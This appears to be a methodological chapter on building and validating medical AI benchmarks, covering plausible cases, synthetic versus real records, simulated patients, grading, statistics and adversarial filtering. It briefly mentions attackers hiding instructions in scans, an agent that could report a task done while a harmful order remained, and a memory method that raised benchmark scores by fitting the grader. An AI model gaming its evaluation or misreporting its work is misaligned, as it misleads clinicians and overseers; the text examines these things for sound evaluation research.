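Faults in the record are easy to overlook. *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data from breast cancer* (Hart and Bergamaschi, 2026) tested whether models could extract data from pathology reports. One of its synthetic cases reads "Tumor Site (Note B): At least:. nan. Found number 8". The expected answer is a distance from the nipple, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took the number to mean "8 o'clock" and failed. Its guess was reasonable, because doctors describe positions in the breast by the clock face. But no pathologist would have written that sentence, which contains "nan", a computer's marker for a missing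 value.

Using real data makes a task realistic only in the parts that the data supply. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,000 real hospital admissions, but its requests are the kind in the table's third row, with eight options to choose from. PhysicianBench goes further by also taking its requests from real consultations.

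### How many tests are plausible

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies of robustness, which is a model's ability to keep performing when its input is altered or misleading. For each study, two physicians judged whether a clinician could plausibly ask the questions it used in routine work. They rated 11 studies (33%) plausible, 19 implausible and three "mixed".

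Only eight of the 19 studies involving experts were plausible (42%), and Chang and colleagues conclude that expert involvement is not enough to make a test clinically valid. But the share was lower without experts, at three of 14 (21%). There are too few studies to show that experts helped, though the results don't suggest that experts made no difference. Some of the 19 studies also tested deliberate attacks on a model, which were not meant to look routine.

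The reviewers sorted the 19 implausible studies into three types:

| Violation | Studies | Decision rule | Borderline case that is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | The test depends on an intent to deceive, such as asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is right, or hiding instructions in an image | Wrong information that could come from a patient's memory, a handover mistake or incomplete notes, if the user is seeking clarification |
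| Attribute mutation | 1 | The study swaps a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex, without a clinical reason | A correction or later update that fits the patient's timeline |
| Workflow violation | 3 | The input has a form that does not occur in clinical work, such as artificial placeholders over the medical terms | Missing information that the record describes as "unknown" or "not documented" |

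The first borderline case covers Cancer-Myth, which the review counts as plausible, because patients really do ask questions that contain false beliefs.

The rule on attribute mutation could mislead someone building matched pairs. If a test-maker changes a patient's sex and gives the model only the finished case, the case describes an ordinary patient. Each finished case needs to be plausible, with a history that still fits the patient.

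The review also counts mARC-QA as plausible. One mARC-QA question describes a patient with no brain, eyes or limbs, who has an invented condition that Kim and colleagues call "Nobrain syndrome". Another is set in the emergency department of a space station. Both pass because Chang and colleagues judge the intent and form of a request, not whether its content is correct, and a doctor could well ask what to do about a lethargic patient on warfarin.

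By contrast, the review classes a 2024 study by Safrai as intentional misrepresentation. That study tested whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice, though small talk is common in real consultations. A definition based on whether the situation could occur might reverse both classifications. The 33% therefore depends heavily on the definition, and Chang and colleagues call their classification preliminary. A test-maker can give readers more information by judging the patient, record, request and workflow separately. The "Nobrain" question would fail on the patient but could still pass on the request.

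### What an implausible test can show

The best defence of an implausible test is that it can show that a model is capable of a particular error. A single failure on the "Nobrain" question is enough to show that a model can overlook a decisive fact, though not how often this happens with real patients. Chang and colleagues accept this defence and recommend using stress tests and plausible tests together. They also say that the existing robustness studies cannot support conclusions about whether a system is ready for use in hospitals.

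Some implausible inputs matter because somebody may create them on purpose. An attacker could hide instructions in a scan, for example, even though doctors don't do this in routine work. The rarity of such images in a hospital's archive would offer little reassurance, because an attacker chooses when to send one.

For accidental errors, the main objection is that the question's strangeness may cause the failure. A model might treat the missing brain as a misprint and answer a more plausible question instead. The gallbladder version can test this. A model that fails on both patients probably has a general problem with exceptions that decide the answer. If it fails only on the patient without a brain, the error may never appear in a hospital.

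| Kind of test | What a confirmed failure supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible stress test | The model can make this error | Whether it would do so with a patient whom a doctor could meet |
| Plausible case written for the test | The error can occur in ordinary clinical work | How often the trigger arises |
| Random sample of real cases | An estimate of how often the error occurs where the sample came from | The rate elsewhere, and the effect of triggers too rare to appear in the sample |

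### Scores on synthetic and real material

Hart and Bergamaschi's study comes closest to keeping the task the same and changing only the records. Seven models extracted the same kinds of data from 864 synthetic cases and from 90 real pathology reports, in which experts had marked 6,651 values. The models found 90–98% of the values in the synthetic cases but only 62–88% of those in the real reports. The researchers report drops of 11 to 32 percentage points, but they compare overall accuracy on one set with the share of values found on the other. When the share of values found is used for both sets, the drops are 10 to 28 points.

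The seven models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the synthetic cases were good enough to pick the best model. But the share of values each model missed was roughly four to six times as large in the real reports, so a hospital that relied on the synthetic cases would have expected far too few errors.

*Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* used only synthetic cancer records. Real records are harder, perhaps because they often contain personal shorthand, unusual abbreviations and contradictions between documents, which the synthetic ones probably lacked. The researchers treat the high accuracy they measured as an upper bound.

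A larger comparison gave a less orderly result. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on 852 standardized scenarios and 365 scenarios built from real laboratory reports. They scored each answer by the share of points it earned on a list of criteria, and gave no points if it contained a safety-critical error. Scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.658 on the standardized scenarios and from 0.182 to 0.447 on the real ones. The order also changed considerably:

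| System | Standardized scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 (1st) | 0.374 (2nd) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 (2nd) | 0.252 (7th) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 (3rd) | 0.213 (9th) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 (4th) | 0.345 (3rd) |
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 (7th) | 0.447 (1st) |

The rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But with ten systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative.

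The two sets differ in more than realism. A standardized scenario states the clinical question and includes only the facts needed to answer it, in 93 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. A real-world scenario presents a whole laboratory report, averaging 666 tokens, and leaves the model to find the problem. The grading criteria also differ, as many of those for the real reports require the model to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt does not ask for one. The models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information but only 16.5% of those for matching it to evidence. The researchers could isolate the effect of using a full report by asking the same explicit question about the full report and a shortened version, then grading both answers by the same criteria.

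Real questions are also subject to selection effects. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The questions included 620 that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, and 187 hypothetical ones from OpenAI's HealthBench. OpenEvidence did best on both sets. For accuracy, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on the real questions and 14.1 on HealthBench.

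OpenEvidence's maker collected the data under a plan agreed with the researchers, and the real questions came from its own users. Feng and colleagues discuss another study, with questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, in which general-purpose models did better. Doctors may ask the two tools different things, so a test-maker should say where real questions came from. The OpenEvidence questions had also lost some context, because the researchers excluded follow-up questions and had a language model lightly rewrite the rest to protect privacy.

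On MR-Bench, the best model, GPT-5, averaged 64.1%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the gains medical models make on exams fail to carry over to real clinical tasks, but their results are more mixed. Twelve medical models beat the general models they were built from on a set of mostly exam-style benchmarks, and ten of them also did so on MR-Bench. MedGemma 4B is the clearest exception, scoring 17% higher than its base model on the exam-style benchmarks and 27% lower on MR-Bench. Scores may also be low partly because the answer key records what the hospital did, when another drug could sometimes have been just as good.

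Gong and colleagues' review of 39 benchmarks found scores of 84–90% on tests of medical knowledge and 45–69% on tests of practice. The review compares different benchmarks with different scoring methods, and some of the practice tests are simulations, so the gap does not measure the effect of real data. The 69% figure is MedAgentBench's launch score, which is now out of date. In a more direct comparison cited in the review, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% with a written case summary to 62.7% when the information came through a conversation.

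### Simulated patients

Tests that involve conversation often use another language model to play the patient. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) compared simulated patients' replies with those of real patients. The simulated patients were too polite, organised and medically coherent. Real patients spoke in fragments, and their personalities and emotions varied more.

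Testing a system with simulated users instead of people can change its score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who worked with an agent on 165 non-medical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulation overstated success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so a test-maker cannot correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

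Making the simulated patient vaguer may help. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared an ordinary simulator's final reply with a vaguer one in 41 dialogues. They preferred the vaguer reply in 19 cases and the ordinary one in 10, and rated the other 12 comparable. Chance could explain this difference, but the physicians said vagueness made the dialogue feel authentic.

Benchmark developers seldom have real patient conversations for comparison because privacy rules restrict access. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) instead uses dialogue with actors trained to play patients, and acknowledges that this standard is imperfect. An actor knows the case, but a real patient may not know which symptom matters.

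A simulated patient who volunteers too much can keep a task from testing the weakness it targets. Suppose the weakness is that a model accepts a patient's explanation for knee pain without asking when treatment ended. If the patient volunteers that chemotherapy finished five years ago, the model no longer needs to ask. The test-maker can script what the patient says about the decisive fact and what the patient reveals only when asked, then let the simulator improvise the rest.

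### Comparing tasks with real records

The simplest check is to measure the same features in the tasks and in a sample of real records. Each task may seem realistic even when the set as a whole is too uniform, so reviewing tasks one at a time is not enough. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels about 1,000 real conversations and their simulated counterparts on eight dimensions, then compares the distributions.

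Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, show how to do this with patient cases. They randomly sampled 50,000 assessments from a year of calls, online forms and visits to Germany's urgent-care service. A program grouped similar assessments and produced one representative case for each of 514 groups, which covered 96.8% of the sample. Each case's weight is the number of assessments in its group.

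The researchers compared the weighted cases with the original sample. Women were overrepresented by 13.5% and patients aged 14 to 49 by 8%. The cases also contained 4.3 more answered questions on average than the real assessments, because the program favoured complete ones. Even cases built from real data can therefore be more complete than those seen in practice. Groups with fewer than 30 assessments dropped out unless they consisted entirely of emergencies, so a rare trigger could disappear.

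Because a failure-targeted benchmark includes the trigger on purpose, the right comparison is with real records that also contain it. For the weakness in which a model uses an outpatient creatinine result instead of the one from an emergency admission, a test-maker might find the following. The numbers are invented:

| Feature | 30 generated notes | 50 real notes with both results | Change to the tasks |
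|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 150 words | 900 words | Add ordinary history and examination findings |
| Time between the two results | Always 6 days | 1 day to 3 months | Vary the interval |
| Other laboratory results | 2 | 35 | Add results from the same visits |
| Word "admission" beside the correct result | 30 notes | 20 notes | Remove it from some notes, but keep the visit identifiable |

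The search for matching records also shows how common the trigger is. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen records contains the trigger, it probably occurs in no more than about 0.1% of records at that hospital.

### Sorting real and generated cases

Another check is to mix real and generated cases, remove the labels and ask clinicians to tell them apart. Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026) included a version of this check in a teaching experiment with 386 medical students and resident doctors, reported in *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*. Each participant read five surgical cases, either all compiled by clinicians from real cases or all written by Gemini 3.0 Pro from the same originals.

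| Judgement | Real cases | AI-written cases |
|---|---|---|
| "Real" | 80.6% | 51.3% |
| "AI-generated" | 10.3% | 23.4% |
| Uncertain | 9.1% | 25.3% |

Participants called real cases real much more often than AI-written ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, although the 51.3% might suggest they were guessing. For the most complex cases, which were acute emergencies, they rated the AI-written versions about half a point less realistic on a five-point scale. Three professors of surgery had unanimously approved every case, so expert review evidently misses some problems that a comparison with real cases reveals.

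A test-maker could ask a clinician who knows the specialty to sort 30 real and 30 generated cases, all in the same layout. Someone who guesses will sort 37 or more of the 60 correctly less than 5% of the time, so a score of at least 37 suggests that the clinician can tell the two kinds apart. The clinician should also give a reason for each choice. If the reason is "too neatly written", the notes may need to be rougher, but if it is "nobody would give this drug here", the task itself needs to be fixed.

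### Checking whether models rank alike

If real cases with known answers are available, the test-maker can run several models on both the benchmark tasks and the real cases and compare the rankings. Hart and Bergamaschi's study found identical rankings for seven models, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times. But the error rates in that study were several times higher on the real cases, so the test-maker should compare failure rates as well as rankings.

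The choice of models affects how much a matching order proves. If the models have almost the same ability, small random differences will change their order. If they range from very weak to very strong, almost any two medical tests will rank them alike, whether or not either test measures the intended weakness. A more informative measure is each model's failure rate on trap cases minus its rate on control cases, calculated separately for the generated and real sets. If a model does well on the controls but poorly on the traps in both sets, that is good evidence that the generated tasks have captured a weakness that also affects performance on real cases.

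## Scoring the test and reading the result

Failure rates on trap and control cases depend on how the test-maker decides that an answer is wrong. Benchmarks mostly use four grading methods, alone or together. The potassium task from MedAgentBench, for a patient at 3.2 mEq/L, shows how they differ:

| Method | What earns a pass | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The final answer is [3.2] | Rejects a correct answer in another format |
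| Check of the resulting record | The record contains new orders for 30 mEq of potassium and a blood test at 8 the next morning | Reveals what the agent did but not why |
| Step-by-step checkpoints | The agent finds the latest result, works out the dose and places both orders | Can fail an agent that takes another valid route |
| Model judge | A language model decides that the agent's note explains the treatment correctly | Makes errors of its own |

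### Exact match and checks of the record

Exact-match scoring costs almost nothing and always gives the same answer the same score, but it can measure how well a model follows a format more than its ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened 56 benchmarks and excluded four because their rankings reflected how well models followed the output format. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues had the same problem when they asked their agent for a patient's average heart rate over the last 6 and 12 hours. For patients with no readings, the agent answered −1, the code for missing data. The grading program expected −1 twice, so it marked the answer wrong. Test-makers can prevent most such errors by stating the format in the instruction and accepting equivalent forms, such as 93, 93.0 and "93.0 mg/dL".

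If a task ends in an action, the record is better evidence than the agent's final message. In another of their tasks, the agent had to stop every drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm in a particular way. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed a second order that named the drug only in free text. An agent could report this task as done, and the remaining order would be visible only in the record.

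The grading program should compare the whole record before and after the run, because an agent can place the right order and also place a harmful one.

### Right answers from wrong methods

A wrong method sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose a patient has glucose readings of 180, 210 and 240 mg/dL in the last 24 hours and an older one of 210. The correct 24-hour average is 630 ÷ 3 = 210. An agent that includes the older reading gets 840 ÷ 4 = 210 and passes.

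Record checks have the same gap. An agent that orders 30 mEq of potassium for every patient, without looking up any results, passes when the patient's potassium is 3.2. It fails when the level is 4.1 and the patient needs none, and when the level is 3.0 and the patient needs 50 mEq.

It is safer to let the outcome decide the pass, using data chosen as carefully as for a boundary task, than to have a program fail any agent that did not request exactly 24 hours of readings. An agent may fetch a week of readings and discard the old ones itself, which is just as valid. The request log is better used to explain failures.

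### What checkpoints add

Checkpoints show where a long task went wrong. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares models across medical benchmarks, ran PhysicianBench on newer models than the benchmark's creators had tested. Among the ten models that did best in the project overall, Claude Fable 5.1 completed the largest share of PhysicianBench tasks, 62%, and passed about 91% of the individual checkpoints. A hospital needs both figures because task completion shows how often the work needs correcting, while the checkpoint rate shows how much of it is sound.

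The project also reports how often agents failed each type of checkpoint, which the original PhysicianBench analysis left open:

| Type of checkpoint | Share of all checkpoints | Share of failures, ten models | Median failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 53% | 51% | 12.8% |
| Carrying out actions | 17% | 22% | 17.4% |
| Documentation | 15% | 19% | 14.6% |
| Data retrieval | 15% | 7% | 4.9% |

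Clinical reasoning accounts for half the failures because it accounts for half the checkpoints. These agents were more likely to fail at carrying out an action than at reasoning about it, so a test-maker who relied on failure counts alone would probably have chosen the wrong weakness.

### Model judges

Free-text advice usually needs a judge, and hiring doctors to grade thousands of answers is too expensive, so benchmarks often use a language model. HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 to apply criteria that physicians wrote. *InclusionMed* used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade its own diagnostic benchmark, and ranked models on reasoning by averaging their scores on the two tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second. They may well be the best at reasoning, but OpenAI models did all the judging, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own answers. Regrading a sample with clinicians and with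 another company's model would show whether the order holds.

In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), giving DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer raised its accuracy as a judge by 4.74 percentage points on ordinary samples but lowered it by 1.66 points on adversarial ones. A judge that works well on routine questions therefore needs a separate check on adversarial ones, even if it has the reference answer.

Judges can also refuse to answer. One judge in *JudgeSense* (2026) declined a quarter of the items in one test, while another declined none. This matters in medicine, where answers about overdoses or suicide are the most likely to provoke a refusal. Suppose a judge grades 75 of 100 answers and passes 60. The pass rate among graded answers is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85%, depending on how many of the 25 ungraded answers deserve to pass.

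*JudgeSense* also recommends reporting what a system with no ability would score. On threshold tasks, an agent that never orders anything provides this baseline.

### How far chance can move a score

ART's two threshold scores, 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for GPT-4o-mini, are 6 percentage points apart. If each model had attempted its own independent sample of 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be

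1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 200 + 0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 200) = 0.093

or about 9 points. The true gap could be anything from 3 points in GPT-4o-mini's favour to 15 in Claude's, so the result does not show which model is better.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and conditional logic | 38% | 32% | 6 points | −3 to 15 |
| Aggregation | 64% | 28% | 36 points | 27 to 45 |

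The aggregation gap is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the "projected" scores came from only 50 tasks per category, the gap would still exceed the margin, which would then be 18 points.

Both models attempted the same tasks, however, so a paired analysis is better. It compares the models task by task. Tasks that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, and the comparison rests on the tasks where only one succeeds. On 200 tasks, Claude's 38% is 76 correct answers and GPT-4o-mini's 32% is 64. These totals are compatible with very different results:

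| Both right | Only Claude right | Only GPT-4o-mini right | Both wrong | Gap and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 4 | 120 | 6 ± 4.3 points |
| 30 | 46 | 34 | 90 | 6 ± 8.7 points |

In the first row, the models do poorly on the same tasks, and Claude does better on 16 of the 20 tasks where their results differ. That is good evidence that Claude is the better model. The second row is not enough to tell which model is better. Mantravadi and colleagues do not report results for each task, so nobody can tell which row is closer to the actual results.

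Even paired tests cannot distinguish models that are nearly equal. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in which exact paired tests could not distinguish any two adjacent entries in the top thirty.

Related tasks widen all these margins because each adds less information than an independent task would. If ART's 200 threshold tasks were 50 patients with four phrasings each, and results for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only 80 independent tasks. The margin on the threshold gap would grow from 9 points to 15.

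### From a targeted score to an everyday estimate

A failure rate on trigger cases becomes an estimate of everyday performance only when the test-maker combines it with two other figures, the share of ordinary work that contains the trigger and the failure rate on everything else:

overall failure rate = share with trigger × failure rate with trigger + share without × failure rate without

Suppose an agent fails 60% of trigger cases, which make up 2% of a hospital's work, and 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

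0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061

or 6.1%. The result depends on the assumed 2%:

| Share of work with the trigger | Overall failure rate | Share of all failures due to trigger cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3% | 6% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 20% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 39% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 57% |

Each additional percentage point of trigger cases adds 0.55 points to the overall failure rate. If the hospital found the trigger in 6 of 300 randomly chosen records, the true share of trigger cases could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%, and the overall failure rate from 5.4% to 7.4%.

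The overall rate can make a dangerous weakness look minor. With 2,000 requests a day, this agent would get 40 trigger cases and fail 24 of them. If those are potassium orders, the 24 failures matter more to the hospital than the difference between 5% and 6.1%.

The formula needs a failure rate measured on trigger cases that were not selected for difficulty. A 60% failure rate measured after adversarial filtering applies only to cases kept because the target model got them wrong, and the rate across all cases with the trigger may be much lower. To estimate the everyday rate, a test-maker should set aside a random sample of drafts before filtering, have clinicians check them, and measure the failure rate on that sample.

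### Selection effects

Choosing benchmark tasks because a particular model failed them puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose the model always fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and has a 10% chance of failing each of the other 900. In one run it fails 100 + 90 = 190 tasks, which become the benchmark. When it attempts them again, it fails the same 100 but only about 9 of the other 90. Its score rises from 0% to 43% even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who had updated the model between the two runs might credit the update for this gain.

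Li measured this effect for benchmarks that use a panel of models as the filter, such as BigCodeBench-Hard, which keeps coding tasks that fewer than half of its panel solve. One model's answer affects whether a task is kept only when the other models' results leave the task exactly at the threshold. The benchmark then keeps the task if the model fails it and drops the task if the model solves it, so being on the panel can never raise a model's score on the same answers used for filtering.

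In Li's simulations with BigCodeBench tasks, being on the panel used to select the tasks lowered a model's score by about 4.1 percentage points when the panel had eight models and 0.4 when it had 96. With a single target model, as in each run of the Cancer-Myth loop, the model scores zero on the answers used for selection because only questions it failed are kept.

Li had the panel vote with answers to one prompt format and scored its members on their answers to another, to separate the penalty due to the model from the penalty due to those particular answers. About a third of the penalty remained. This differs slightly from a rerun because the prompt changed too. Related models also had slightly lower scores. When half of an eight-model panel came from one model family, other members of that family scored about 0.7 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

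If people want the target models' scores despite this handicap, the test-maker should rerun those models on the finished benchmark and list their scores separately, with a note that the models were used to select the tasks.

### HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has a subset called HealthBench Hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes it as 1,000 especially difficult cases that most models fail. OpenAI published scores for seven of its models on both:

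| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 21.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 23.8 |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 28.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 54.3% | 25.5% | 28.8 |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 32.6 |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 32.0 |

HealthBench's criteria award points for good content and deduct them for harmful or incorrect content. GPT-4o's zero therefore means that the deductions at least cancelled the credit, and some of its answers may still have been useful. The 32% is a better guide to its everyday performance, though still an imperfect one.

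The seven models rank in the same order on the hard subset as on the full set, but their scores are further apart, which makes the hard subset useful for comparing them. Older models' answers could have influenced which cases were chosen as hard, but the GPT-5 models' answers could not, because those models came out after HealthBench. Even so, gpt-5-main lost about as many points on the hard subset as the older o3, so the chart shows no clear sign that the selection distorted the comparison.

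HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, mixes hard and easier cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI designed it to be difficult and used targeted filtering. Hard examples are about 3.5 times as common in it as in the pool they came from. Suppose that 10% of the pool is hard and that a model earns 30 points on hard cases and 60 on the rest. It would score 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 60 = 57 on the pool. On the benchmark, where 35% of cases would then be hard, it would score 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 60 = 49.5. Anyone who knows which cases are hard and how common they were in the pool can estimate the pool score by reweighting the benchmark results. Even then, the pool may differ from what doctors ordinarily ask.

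### The objection to adversarially collected tests

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They worry that this practice rewards models for being different instead of better. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 100 tasks, with no overlap. A benchmark made from A's failures gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 100%, although they are equally good, because it includes none of the tasks that B fails. Selecting only failures also removes tasks that test skills the target model has mastered, so a new model could lose one of those skills without anyone noticing.

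Dynabench is a platform on which people try to write questions that fool a model and other people check the results. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend this approach by arguing that worst-case performance matters more than average performance once a system is in critical use. They accept that the questions may depend too heavily on the target model and suggest using several different models at once. They also suggest combining adversarial questions with natural ones and continuing to test on earlier rounds, so that old skills are still measured.

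Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the objection with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each model in turn to filter four sets of language questions, then scored all the models on the questions that remained. Filtering with stronger models made the questions harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

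The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and all but the weakest fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model as they did. Some of this change is probably noise, because scores that are all close to guessing easily change order. Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed.

These results support Bowman and Dahl's argument about rankings. The case against testing for a named weakness is much weaker, and they say that expert-written sets can help diagnose specific failures. A test-maker can avoid most of the problem by writing trap and control cases for a known trigger and keeping them whether or not a model fails. ART's makers chose patients by their data and kept the tasks that models passed. Cancer-Myth is more vulnerable to the problem because of its adversarial filter.

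Bowman and Dahl also give a statistical reason to prefer difficult tests. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy takes a few thousand examples. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, even though it removes the same share of errors. Targeting a weakness raises the failure rate, so researchers can detect an improvement with far fewer examples.

### When to retire a category

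*InclusionMed* runs eight models on each benchmark and excludes the benchmark if the best three all score at least 85, or if the standard deviation of the eight scores is 4 points or less. It excluded three tests of medical knowledge under the first condition and HealthBench under the second, and kept PhysicianBench.

This rule suits a ranking, but both conditions can mislead when the purpose is to find dangerous errors. An agent that scores 85% on drug-order traps still gets about one in seven wrong. If all eight models fail 60–65% of the traps, their scores barely differ, but a hospital would want to know that they fail so often.

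The test-maker should decide in advance what failure rate is acceptable for each failure-targeted category, then retire the category once the models in use are reliably below that rate. Passing 200 varied traps without a failure rules out a failure rate above about 1.5%, a limit that may be low enough for documentation errors but too high for fatal dosing errors.

A retired category should no longer count toward the headline score, but it should stay in the test suite. Kiela and colleagues compare dropping old rounds to throwing away software tests because new ones exist. Running twenty of ART's solved retrieval tasks after every software update would be enough to check whether old failures have returned.

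### Writing new tasks and keeping some private

Developers can train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, so a test-maker needs a supply of new ones. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) recommends private benchmarks or ones whose content changes continually. With a good template, the test-maker can substitute new patients, drugs and values, recompute the answers and have clinicians check the changes, but the trigger for the reasoning weakness has to stay the same.

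New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running two or three unchanged models on both sets shows the difference. If those models fail 40% of the old tasks and 25% of the new ones, a new model's 25% failure rate on the new set is not evidence of progress.

The test-maker can publish the definition of the trigger, the grading program and a few sample tasks, and keep the scored tasks and their answers private. But outsiders then cannot audit the scored tasks. Ye and colleagues, for instance, could correct MedCalc-Bench only because its answers were public. If the test-maker releases each set of tasks when a new one replaces it, outsiders can audit the old set later without spoiling the current test.

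The tasks in a private benchmark also need to come from private sources. InclusionMed's diagnostic benchmark is private, but its 312 cases come from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The project removed the diagnoses from the cases, but a model trained on the journal may still match the cases to their published diagnoses.

### Telling a repair from training on the test

A higher score on old tasks can mean that a developer has fixed the weakness or that the model has learned the test. New tasks with the same trigger help to separate the two, and controls show whether the fix has caused a new problem:

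| Old traps | New traps | Controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Unchanged | The developer repaired the weakness |
| Better | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model learned the old tasks |
| Better | Better | Worse | The model now sees traps everywhere, as with Cancer-Myth's monitoring agent |

Work by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, presented at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing in 2026, shows how hard the distinction can be to make. They raised their agent's score on MedAgentBench from 91% to 98% by adding a memory of past failures. For each failed task, they gave a language model the agent's answer and the grading program's output, and instructed it to consider what the program tests. The model then wrote a short rule for the agent to follow in future.

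One rule required the agent to treat a missing HbA1c result as more than a year old and so order a new test. The original instruction didn't cover missing results, and the rule filled that gap with the benchmark's own convention. A hospital might want an agent to learn its conventions this way, but the gain in score is not evidence of better reasoning.

The researchers set aside some tasks for testing, but these came from the same ten templates as the tasks used to build the memory. The agent scored 91%, failing only 27 of the 300 tasks, so it cannot have supplied the 50 failures needed for the planned five from each template. The paper does not make clear how many of the tasks counted in the 98% score were new to the memory.

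One observation does suggest that the repair extended beyond HbA1c. After the agent received the HbA1c rule, it also stopped ordering unnecessary blood tests for patients with normal potassium, although no rule mentioned potassium.

The team also built 300 new tasks. OpenAI's o3 drafted candidates from two patients' records, ten existing tasks and a list of the agent's tools. A physician rated the drafts and chose ten, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients. A colleague who had not seen the tasks then ran the unchanged agent on them, and it completed 266 (88.7%).

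The score fell 2.3 points from the original 91%, well within the margin of error of about 5 points. This is good evidence that the redesigned agent had not merely adapted to MedAgentBench's wording. It is weaker evidence about the potassium error, because the new tasks are less ambiguous and mostly test other things. One new task could trigger the same error, because it requires the agent to order both a new scan and a referral if a patient has a kidney tumour and the last scan is more than three months old. Running the agent on patients with recent scans, with and without the memory, would show whether it had learned that one condition can govern two actions.
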